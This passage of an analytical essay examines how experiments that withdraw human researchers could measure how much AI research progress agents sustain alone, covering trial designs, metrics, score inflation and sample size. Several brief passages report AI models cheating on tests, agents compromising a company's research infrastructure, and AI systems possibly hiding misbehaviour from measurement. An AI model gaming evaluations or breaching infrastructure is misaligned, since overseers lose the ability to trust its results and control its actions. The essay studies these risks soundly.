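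The discussion of Kwa's estimate gives some evidence of how much coding and other research work depend on each other. If neither could replace the other at all, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled researchers' output of useful code, because the non-coding half of their work would then fill all their time. Code output rose eightfold, so either the two can partly replace each other or much of the new code adds little.

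### How many arms the trial needs

A trial needs 2^*k* arms to measure every combination of *k* roles, because each role is either present or absent. Two roles need four arms, three need eight, and all seven need 128. Testing the seven roles one at a time, plus one arm with everybody and one with nobody, takes only nine arms, but it can't show which roles compensate for each other's absence.

A fractional design runs a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. It saves arms by assuming that some joint effects are small, and it can go badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose direction and judgement cover for each other as in the first example, while removing engineering always costs another 10%. The experimenters run only four of the eight possible arms:

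| Roles removed | Loss of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Engineering and direction | 15% |
| Engineering and judgement | 15% |
| Direction and judgement | 40% |

To estimate the effect of engineering, the experimenters compare the arms without engineers, which lose an average of 15%, with the arms that have them, which lose 20%. Removing the engineers appears to raise progress by 5 points when it actually lowers it by 10, because the four arms can't distinguish the effect of engineering from the joint effect of the other two roles.

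For seven roles, a standard design with 16 arms avoids this error by separating the average effect of each role from the joint effects of pairs, if joint effects of three or more roles are negligible. However, it can only measure the joint effects of the 21 possible pairs in groups of three, so if a group showed a large effect, the experimenters couldn't tell which of its three pairs caused it.

Sixteen comparable research groups would still be far more than a company is likely to set aside. A more realistic trial might combine the roles into two bundles, one for making decisions (setting direction, judging results, allocating compute and managing) and one for carrying out the work (designing experiments, engineering and watching runs). Four arms would then be enough to measure the loss from removing each bundle and from removing both. A company that can run only two arms should remove everyone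 from one of them, because tests that remove one role at a time cannot establish the effect of removing all of them together.

### Human help after people leave

People can still contribute to the unstaffed arm after they withdraw, both through work they did beforehand (carry-over) and through new help. Banning all of this would be impractical, since the agents' training data is largely human writing. The experimenters can instead set a rule for each type of help and record the help given, so that readers can judge how much it mattered.

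| Human input | Rule | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans | Freeze them on the day people leave | Every experiment that agents take from a plan |
| Prepared task queues | Give both arms the same queue | The hours of work in it at the start, and the date it runs out |
| Evaluation code | Lock a copy for the final scoring and let agents edit another | Who wrote each test, and every change the agents make |
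| Outside contractors | Allow physical repairs, but count advice or ratings as human research | Hours worked, sorted by role |
| Published papers | Choose a cut-off date or allow all papers, with the same rule in both arms | The publication date of each paper that agents use |
| Staff who answer a question | Use one written channel and give no unprompted advice | The question, the answer, the role involved and what the agents would otherwise have done |

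The plans and experiment queues that people leave behind help most early on, so experimenters should label each experiment as inherited or new. Analysts could then see how much of the progress came from ideas the agents had after people left.

Evaluation code contains human judgement about what counts as success, which is easy to overlook because nobody has to touch the code during the trial. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test removes human engineering, since nobody helps Claude during it, but leaves human direction and judgement in place, because people chose the goal and wrote the checks.

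Whether the agents should be allowed to read new papers depends on what the company wants to know. To test whether it could manage without its own researchers, the company should let the agents read new papers, because it would still have access to them. To test whether AI research as a whole could continue without people, it should exclude papers published after the day of the withdrawal, because any new paper by a human researcher is outside help. A company that gains a lot from reading its competitors' work could get a high retained share on the first test and a low one on the second.

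Whether a contractor's work counts as human input to the research depends on their role. A technician who replaces a broken machine isn't doing research, but a contractor who rates which of two model answers is better is supplying judgement. Sorting contractors' hours by role prevents a company from sending its staff home and then buying the same work elsewhere.

Conversations with staff are the hardest to measure, because their value depends little on how long they take. Imagine that in a three-month trial the agents ask only one question, which is whether the large gain in their latest experiment is real. A researcher checks for two minutes and replies that some test questions have leaked into the training data. If the agents would otherwise have spent three weeks building on the false result, the answer saved almost a quarter of the trial. Before they see an answer, the agents should therefore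 write down what they intend to do next. The analysts can then count how many answers changed a decision and estimate the value of each change.

The experiment also needs a rule for informal contact. Wilmers and colleagues describe Anthropic's agents taking part in Slack conversations and scheduling meetings. If agents in the unstaffed arm could still read messages from researchers in the staffed arm, they would receive new human ideas every day without asking any questions. The same applies to any code that the staffed arm adds to a shared codebase. The experimenters would have to cut off the agents' access to both on the first day.

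Some human contact might have to continue for safety reasons. IT之家 reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. That would be around 650 human reviews over three months. Reviewers who can only stop an action or let it go ahead would add little to the research. If they also explain why an experiment is flawed, they are judging results, and the experimenters should record their comments as they would any other answer from staff.

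## How research progress is measured during the trial

To calculate the retained share, the experimenters need a number for each arm's progress. Companies often ask their staff how much more they get done with AI, but the unstaffed arm has no staff to survey. Surveys are also weak evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI made their work three times faster, but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

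### Benchmark scores and merged indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each arm could train a model at the end of the trial, and the analysts could compare its score with the score of the model both arms started from. Testing a finished model is quick, but METR's Becker observed, in a talk summarised by AI Engineer, that benchmarks increasingly go from informative to saturated in a short time.

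A saturated benchmark makes human researchers look less necessary than they are. Suppose the starting model scores 85%, and mistakes in the answer key stop any model from scoring above 95%. If the staffed arm reaches 95% and the unstaffed arm reaches 93%, the unstaffed arm has gained 8 points to the staffed arm's 10. The retained share is therefore 80%, even if the staffed arm's model would do much better on harder questions.

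The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces this problem by merging many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which in its standard form gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model 10 points more capable scores 73%. Going from 30 to 40 points above the difficulty only raises the score from 95% to 98%, but both steps are 10 points on the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can also estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks. The experimenters could therefore add harder tests during a trial without starting again.

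An index still depends on what goes into it, and careful measures of AI progress can give different results. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It compares this with a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's time-horizon measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

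METR has since had to rebuild its own measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

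### Compute efficiency and new training methods

A model can score higher on benchmarks and indices simply because the company trained it on a larger cluster. To isolate the contribution of research, the analysts can fix a target score and measure how much compute each arm's best training recipe needs to reach it.

Suppose the original recipe needs 100 units of compute. After the trial, the staffed arm's recipe needs 25 and the unstaffed arm's needs 50. The staffed arm has halved the requirement twice and the unstaffed arm once, so the retained share is 50%.

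This measure requires several training runs, but they can be small, so the analysts could repeat it every few weeks. The main risk is that agents shift compute to a step that the measure doesn't count. For example, they could have a large model write training data for a small one. The small model would then take little compute to train, but only because much of the compute had already gone into making its data. The analysts should therefore also count the compute used to make data.

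The analysts can also measure the gain from each new training method by training the same model with and without it. If the experimenters have labelled every idea as inherited or new, the analysts can isolate the gains from methods the agents discovered after people left. But an arm might find only two or three important methods in a quarter, so one lucky discovery could decide the result. The gains from different methods also overlap. Two methods that each save 30% of compute might save only 35% together if they fix the same weakness, so the analysts should also test each arm's complete recipe.

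### A 25% slowdown in different units

Suppose the trial in the last example ran for a year, and the cluster that each arm used for training grew fourfold in that time. Cotra defines overall capability, or "effective compute", as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The staffed arm's effective compute has grown 16-fold, or four doublings, and the unstaffed arm's has grown eightfold, or three doublings. The same trial now has several retained shares:

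| What the analysts compare | Staffed arm | Unstaffed arm | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of effective compute | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Compute saved at the target score | 75 units | 50 units | 67% |
| Halvings of the compute needed | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Research labour implied by the halvings | 1 | 0.25 | 25% |

If index points rise in step with doublings of effective compute, the index would show a slowdown of 25%. That would put the company very close to Cotra's full automation, even though it has lost half of its research progress according to the third row. Agents that discovered nothing would still get a retained share of 50% on the index, because the larger cluster alone provides two doublings. Experimenters who want to measure research should therefore use the halvings or keep training compute constant.

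The last row uses Cotra's simple model, in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally. The pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so half the pace implies a quarter of the labour. Cotra's tenfold figure for Anthropic's researchers rests on the same reasoning. Methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, because training compute is still growing at its old rate. Cotra puts this speedup at two to three times, squares it to get a four- to ninefold gain in labour, and raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

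Papers and code have no fixed place in the table. An unstaffed arm with no human reviewers might merge more code than the staffed arm but yield less knowledge from it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its code output almost certainly overstates its gain in productivity.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Even with a good index and unusual access, measurements of a company's progress are imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the assessment in which METR lists data on training and compute and forecasts for a future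 model. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index with many of the company's own benchmarks added. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is a doubling relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

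The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 before recent internal models were added. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a one-off jump, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the data quite well. A jump and a lasting acceleration would lead to very different forecasts, but a year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to clearly tell them apart.

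A human-removal experiment with the same relative error would not be very informative. If its best estimate of the share of progress retained were 75%, the interval would run from about 51% to 95%. That range includes both losing about half of all progress and meeting Greenblatt's strict definition of full automation.

A short trial could be less precise still. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, or about 7 points in three months. A 25% slowdown would put the arms less than 2 points apart. Some pairs of Anthropic models on the graph, which dprkay takes to be versions of the same underlying model, already differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. The public index has wide margins too: Epoch AI's interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. (Some of that error would cancel out in a comparison of two models that took the same tests.)

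METR described its 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration as substantially uncertain. Factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but Anthropic redacted their reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. A trial with two otherwise similar arms would require less judgement about causes, because the experimenters would know what they had changed.

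Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. Full publication might not have settled the matter. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

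Uncertainty like this matters most near a threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. A company should therefore publish its estimated slowdown and the interval, because reporting only whether the slowdown was above or below 25% would leave readers just as badly informed.

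### Raising the score without making progress

All of these measures are proxies for whether the arm has learned how to build better AI, which is harder to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Agents that spend months trying to raise a score could find many ways to do so without improving the research.

Scores can rise without real progress even when agents don't cheat. Suppose agents test 200 changes to a training recipe and none has any real effect. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the 200 will typically look like a gain of about 1.4 points. Agents could also tune a model to the format of the test questions, or collect training data that happens to include some of the answers. In other cases, agents do cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes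 an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 that detected many cases of the model cheating on tests.

Staffed groups also try to raise their scores, but a researcher might wonder why a small change helped so much, or try the new model on their own work and find it no better. Agents can make the same checks, and good instructions would include them. In an unstaffed arm, though, closely related models propose the change, run the test and judge the result, so a mistake that one overlooks is more likely to get past the others. When that happens, the agents build on the false result, and nobody notices that the score no longer measures progress toward the goal.

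Leaked test questions can inflate the retained share. Suppose the staffed arm makes 10 points of real progress, while the unstaffed arm makes 5 and gains another 4 from leaked questions. Analysts would calculate a retained share of 90% when the true share is 50%. If both arms gained 4 points each from leaks, the calculated share would still be too high, at 9/14, or 64%.

Agents can also raise a score by neglecting work that it doesn't measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. If the trial measures only capabilities, an unstaffed arm could appear to do well by moving compute away from safety work. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, since each can make up for some of the others' weaknesses.

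### Held-out tests and blind graders

The most direct protection is a held-out test, written by people outside both arms and stored where the agents can't reach it. The analysts should use it only once, at the end, because every score they report back would help the agents tune their models to it. They can then compare each arm's gains on the held-out and visible tests. In the example with leaked questions, the unstaffed arm would gain 9 points on the visible tests and 5 on the held-out one, and the 4-point difference would measure the score-chasing.

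The experimenters should also decide on the main measure, the unit and the method of analysis before any researchers leave. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much these choices can change the result. A company that chose its method after seeing the results could pick one that supports the conclusion it prefers, even without meaning to.

At the end of the trial, a separate team should retrain both arms' final recipes from scratch, using new random starting points and perhaps ten times as much compute. The new starting points help show whether gains came from lucky runs, and the larger scale helps show whether methods only help small models. Large training runs are expensive, so the team might test only the final recipes and the few methods that seemed to matter most.

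Revenue would be harder for agents to manipulate than a test score, but it is a poor measure of research progress in a trial. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which was growing faster than the others, became a larger share of the total. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and available compute, and could take months to reflect a change in research.

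None of these tests can show whether the research questions in an arm were good. To judge that, the experimenters need experts to grade how sound and useful the results are. Experts are slow and often disagree, but they can recognise a bad research direction before it shows up in a model's scores. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. According to the same update, models were still improving exponentially at some other tasks.

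The graders should not know which arm a result came from, because they might mark down work they knew no person had overseen. Removing names isn't enough, since a report could mention a meeting or contain a researcher's favourite phrases. An agent could rewrite all the reports in the same format, and somebody outside the trial could check that the content hasn't changed. The experimenters can also ask each grader to guess the arm. If half of the reports come from each arm and graders guess correctly 80% of the time, the blinding has failed. The agents should not see any grades until the trial is over, because feedback from the graders would be a form of supervision.

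AI models could grade far more work than people could, but their errors might favour the unstaffed arm. Suppose each arm produces 100 results, and 90 are sound in the staffed arm but only 60 in the unstaffed arm. The true retained share is 60/90, or 67%. An AI grader that accepts every sound result and half of the faulty ones would pass 95 and 80, which raises the measured retained share to 84%. Although the grader applies the same standard to both arms, the unstaffed arm gains more because it has more faulty results that the grader could accept.

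Models also seem weaker at judging open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that in another of METR's new tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are better suited to narrower checks, such as searching training data for test questions or reading transcripts for signs of cheating, as in the review of GPT-5. If a trial produces too much work for people to grade in full, they could grade a random sample from each arm, and analysts could use those grades to estimate and correct the AI grader's errors separately for each arm.

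## Building the staffed comparison

The experimenters can't observe how much progress the unstaffed arm would have made if its people had stayed. They have to estimate it from a second copy of the project, other projects, or the same group at other times.

### Two copies of one project

A company can copy a project on the day the experiment starts and have its researchers keep working on only one of the copies. Both copies get the same compute and start with the same code, models, task queue and human plans, but only the staffed copy gets new plans from people afterwards. This design suits work that a company can't divide, such as developing its next main model.

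The rules for the unstaffed arm keep human messages and code away from the agents, but ideas can also leak the other way. Researchers in the staffed arm could read the agents' results and adopt the best of them, which would speed up the staffed arm and make the agents look worse by comparison. Each arm's results should therefore stay hidden from the other until the end, even though the company may have to wait months to use a good discovery.

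The biggest problem is chance, because two copies would produce different results even if both kept their staff. The AI company Prime Intellect ran about 100 autonomous research runs. In 42 of them, the agents found that repeating a training recipe with the same random seed still gave a slightly different result, and that changing the seed made a much bigger difference. One lucky early result could improve a project's direction for months. The experimenters can estimate how much luck matters by running several unstaffed copies, which need more compute but no more staff. But the one staffed copy could also be lucky or unlucky. If chance affects results equally in both arms, even an unlimited number of unstaffed copies would reduce the standard error of the comparison by only 29% compared with running one.

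Published studies that put people and agents on the same problem keep far fewer conditions equal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, agents and human researchers worked on the same question, and the agents couldn't copy the human papers because they were unpublished. But only the agents had a six-day limit, and the graders knew which work was their own. One grader was also on the team running the study.

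Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, gave three teams of researchers at Microsoft 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. After the teams had settled on their problem, an autonomous pipeline received the same problem statement and wrote a complete draft in the remaining time. The pipeline had less time but was given a problem that people had chosen, and nobody independently scored the papers. All three teams said they couldn't absorb the AI output fast enough, and two admitted they had pressed on instead of checking it. A trial with a staffed arm this rushed would underestimate how much the researchers contribute.

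*When does autoresearch need a human?*, from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, comes closer to a comparison with and without a person. Prolific had an agent run 50 experiments over eight hours to try to improve a small language model. The agent's final recipe scored 0.492 on a measure where the untrained model scores 0.500. A researcher then spent about five minutes asking the same AI model to review those experiments and propose something new, and the resulting recipes scored 0.628 and 0.648.

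However, the staffed attempt came second, so its agents could learn from all 50 earlier experiments. The researcher's request was also so generic that a timer could have sent it. A fairer test would copy the project after the 50th experiment, assign a researcher to one copy and send the same request automatically in the other. If both copies improved equally, the agents would have needed only a better-designed loop.

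### Random assignment of many projects

A company with dozens of smaller projects could pair similar ones and toss a coin to decide which project in each pair loses its staff. Random assignment balances difficulty, staff quality and everything else on average, and the variation between projects lets analysts estimate how much chance affects the results.

The result can still mislead, because a project needs a goal before anyone can assign it to an arm of the trial. If people chose all the goals, the trial measures what people add within projects but not what they add by choosing the goals. The company could instead assign whole research teams that set their own agendas, but it has far fewer teams than projects.

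Findings spread easily when many projects run side by side. In the study Maier describes, 936 agents shared a server for their papers and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. If half of the 35 laboratories had kept their human researchers, those people's ideas would have reached the other half, and the experiment would have underestimated the slowdown from removing researchers.

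Compute can leak as well, which makes the slowdown look too large. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes the same problem in online advertising. Suppose an advertiser always spends its whole $100 budget, and a website tests a better way of matching adverts to users. More of the $100 is spent on users in the test group, so the change appears to raise revenue. But that money would otherwise have been spent on the control group, so introducing the change for everyone would bring in nothing extra.

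In a research trial, the shared cluster is like the advertiser's budget. If ten staffed and ten unstaffed projects share 1,000 processors, and researchers are better than agents at arguing for compute, the staffed projects might end up with 60 processors each and the unstaffed ones with 40. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, this alone would make the unstaffed projects 17% slower than the staffed ones. A company that removed all its researchers would not see this slowdown, because its agents would have the whole cluster.

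Liu and colleagues solve the problem by dividing each advertiser's budget between the arms in advance. A company could likewise give each arm its own part of the cluster and leave any unused compute idle. Otherwise, the unused compute would probably be used elsewhere. OpenAI reports that the compute allocated to its Astra models for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week in August 2026, after new security restrictions on those models. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

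### Alternating staffed and unstaffed periods

A single group can serve as its own comparison if its people repeatedly leave and return, a design called a switchback experiment. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace it to early studies of dairy cows. Researchers alternated each cow's diet and measured its milk, so differences between cows mattered much less. In AI research, alternating periods with and without people would keep the group, its projects and its code the same, and frequent switching would average out most outside changes.

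The design works well for fast effects. If someone has to restart crashed jobs, output should drop within hours after that person leaves and recover within hours after they return. By alternating daily, a company could collect about 20 working days in each condition in two months. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that precision depends on how many times the experimenters assign a condition.

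Alternating staffed and unstaffed weeks can miss the whole effect of human contributions that act slowly. Suppose a permanent absence would eventually slow research by 40%. In each unstaffed week, the slowdown moves an eighth of the way from its current level to 40%. In each staffed week, it shrinks by an eighth. After enough weekly switches, the slowdown rises from 18.7% to 21.3% in every unstaffed week and falls from 21.3% to 18.7% in every staffed week. It averages 20% in both kinds of week, so analysts comparing them would conclude that people make no difference.

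A simulation in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) shows the same failure. The treatment had no immediate effect and a delayed effect of 0.2. A simple comparison of the "on" and "off" periods missed essentially all of the delayed effect. When each unit stayed in one condition for all 14 days, the estimate missed only about a fourteenth of it.

Hu and Wager recommend a burn-in period, which means discarding the data collected just after each switch. If the invented group switched every 26 weeks and the analysts discarded the first 16 weeks each time, they would measure a gap of about 35 percentage points. But one full cycle would take a year, so the company would lose the frequent switching that made alternation attractive.

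A burn-in period also works only if the effects of earlier periods fade. Hu and Wager assume that they fade exponentially, which excludes effects that accumulate or persist. A poor research direction that agents chose in March could still hold the group back in June. People might also spend the staffed periods repairing the agents' mistakes, and the analysts would count that time against the staffed arm.

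### Before and after

The cheapest design compares one group's progress before and after its researchers leave, with a single switch from staffed to unstaffed work. The group and its projects stay the same, but its models and compute may change. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) treats other simultaneous changes as a source of bias separate from carry-over, and with only one switch they cannot average out.

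Growth in compute alone could hide much of a slowdown. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which is growth of about 32% every three months. With the same exponent of 0.45, that would speed up progress by 13%. A true slowdown of 25% would then look like a 15% slowdown.

A new model could reverse the result of a before-and-after comparison. According to Kwa, code output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose the company had removed its researchers at the start of 2026, and this had halved the output it would otherwise have had. Output would still have risen from 2.5 to 2.9 times the old level, and it would have wrongly appeared that the researchers had been slowing the coding down.

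Events can also exaggerate the slowdown. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If its researchers had left that week, the lost training would have looked like an effect of their absence in a before-and-after comparison. A similar group that kept its staff through the same months would reveal such a shock, if it hit both groups equally.

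### Comparing three kinds of team

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues, working with the research organisation GovAI, proposed comparing AI-only, human-only and mixed teams on AI research tasks. The mixed teams would follow rules fixed in advance, which might let people review the AI's work, redirect it, supply context or take over part of the task. The researchers would publish each team's performance as well as the gaps between teams. Including human-only teams would also allow a test for parity.

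Those rules determine how to interpret a win for the mixed teams. If people spent most of their time checking the AI's work, a win would suggest that human oversight still improves the results. If people and AI worked separately on different parts, a win would provide no evidence about oversight.

Chan and colleagues rate the proposal as moderately feasible. Skilled participants are expensive, and the researchers would have to design standard rules for collaboration and run the teams on matching tasks. Adding an AI-only team costs very little where a human baseline already exists.

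They also list four limitations. The comparison has the usual problems of benchmarks, including that it is sensitive to the setup and doesn't closely resemble real research. Human performance is hard to reproduce, so results from different years may not be comparable. The gaps will depend on how expert the participants are. They will also depend on the tasks, since long, ambiguous problems tend to favour collaboration, while well-defined problems that split into parallel parts tend to favour AI alone.

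Experiments on human-AI collaboration usually don't measure how well AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, of which only 171 came with a measurement of AI working alone. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where the experiments also measured AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. A staffed arm therefore won't necessarily be faster than an AI-only arm. But the experiments varied widely in their tasks and participants, so these averages are a weak guide to what would happen at an AI company.

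The GovAI proposal is limited as a human-removal experiment because it uses benchmark tasks instead of long, real projects. People have already chosen each task and decided how to score it, so even the AI-only teams get human direction. The tasks are also usually too short for the teams to run out of human plans, or for an early mistake to spoil months of work. A company could still use the comparison as a pilot to see how much results vary before it pays for a longer trial.

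### Equal compute or equal budget

Removing researchers saves their salaries, and the experimenters have to decide whether the unstaffed arm can spend that money. If the arms have equal compute, the money goes unspent, and the retained share measures how much research the same hardware produces without people. If the arms have equal budgets, the unstaffed arm can buy more compute, and the retained share measures whether the company gets more research for its money with people or without them. Someone who wants to know how much AI research depends on people needs the equal-compute comparison, while a company planning its spending needs the equal-budget one.

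How much the answers differ depends on the fraction of the research budget already spent on compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track this fraction. The table assumes a retained share of 75% at equal compute, an exponent of 0.45 and a budget consisting only of compute and salaries.

| Compute's share of the budget | Extra compute from saved salaries | Retained share at equal budget |
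|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 79% |
| 80% | 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% | 102% |

In the last row, removing people slows research by a quarter at equal compute but slightly speeds it up at equal budget, so the company has reached supremacy by the equal-budget measure.

The unstaffed arm could also match the staffed arm's budget by putting the researchers' cost toward more agents. How much this adds depends on which researchers are removed. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using over $600 of agents a day, at the prices it charges customers, and that the 90th percentile was over $7,000. If a researcher costs $2,000 per working day (an invented figure), the saving would roughly quadruple the median researcher's agent budget but raise a 90th-percentile researcher's by less than 30%.

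An equal-compute trial is also closer to how some forecasters reason about automation. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a laboratory with the same total compute as today's but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less algorithmic progress should expect one with many automated researchers to make much more. An equal-budget trial would mix the effect of losing human labour with the effect of the extra compute.

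### Who agrees to take part

Randomised trials of AI tools have become difficult to run because people don't want to give up the tools. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks, to try to update its early-2025 trial. The developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

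AI appeared to cut the time per task by 18% for the developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and probably too low, because the missing tasks were those where developers expected AI to help most. It is considering shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay and fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but that might discourage even more people from taking part and would make effects harder to detect.

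If the company removes people instead, the agents can't decline to take part, but people still choose which projects to include. They would probably hold back the ones they think need them most. Few managers would volunteer their most important training run. The experiment could therefore underestimate the contribution of people, for much the same reason that METR probably underestimated the contribution of AI.

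Suppose a company has 100 equally large projects. Agents alone would retain 90% of progress on 60 of them and 30% on the other 40, for an average of 66%. If managers withhold half of the harder group, the average for the remaining 80 projects rises to 75%, exactly the limit in Cotra's definition of full automation.

To limit this bias, the company should list every eligible project before the draw and publish how many it exempted and why. The analysts should also count abandoned projects in the arm the draw assigned them to. The company should give the withdrawn researchers leave or unrelated work, because if they joined the staffed projects, those projects would have more people than usual.

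### How large the trial must be

Suppose the staffed arm gains 14 points a year on a capability index and the true slowdown is 25%. The unstaffed arm then gains 10.5 points, so the gap grows by 3.5 points a year. The analysts measure each arm once at the start and once at the end, with an error whose standard deviation is 2 points each time. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the measured gap is

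√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points

To have an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown at the 5% significance level, the trial must run until the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, or 11.2 points. The gap grows by 3.5 points a year, so this takes about 38 months. If the error is only 0.5 points, the standard error is 1 point and the trial takes about 10 months.

This calculation assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, that the slowdown is at full strength from the first day, and that the arms would otherwise make identical progress. The last two assumptions are optimistic. But if both arms start from the same model, the error in their starting scores cancels out, which shortens the trial to 27 or 7 months. If progress were faster, at the 29 points a year of the recent trend on METR's graph for Anthropic, the original 38 months would fall to about 19.

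More projects also shorten the trial. With *n* independent pairs, the standard error of the average gap falls by a factor of √*n*, and so does the time needed:

| Pairs of projects | Months needed, 2-point error | Months needed, 0.5-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 10 |
| 4 | 19 | 5 |
| 16 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 5 | 1.2 |

A small project won't raise a general index by 14 points a year, so each would need its own measure, such as the compute saved on one task. The analysts would also have to allow for luck and differences in difficulty, which a more precise test doesn't reduce. If the standard deviation of progress between projects is half the average, detecting a 25% slowdown takes about 63 projects in each arm. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, it takes about 250. Pairing similar projects would reduce these numbers, but they would increase if projects shared code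 or a manager agent, because one mistake could then affect many projects.

The shortest trials in the table could also miss slow-acting contributions.

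## How long people must be away

People who work with agents already leave them alone every night. In early 2026, METR ran an exercise to see how this might work with much stronger agents. Three staff members spent two hours acting out two working days, with Kwa as game master. They pretended to have agents that succeed half the time at well-defined tasks that take a person 200 hours. The limit for real agents was about 12 hours. The imagined agents might do 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as optimising a clear metric. The researchers therefore had to plan their projects so that one of these tasks was ready each evening.

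A trial that removes people for only a few weeks can make agents seem not to need them. The agents can still draw on carry-over from people's earlier work, and their own bad decisions may take months to do visible harm. Measuring progress only at night, when people are away, would mislead in the same way.

Most participants in the exercise guessed that they would get three to five times as much done as with real agents, though Kwa warned that these guesses may have been too optimistic. Setting priorities and keeping projects organised became bottlenecks, because agents could carry out ideas almost as fast as people had them. If people stopped doing this work, the effects would not show on the first night, and perhaps not in the first week.

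### Contributions that act slowly

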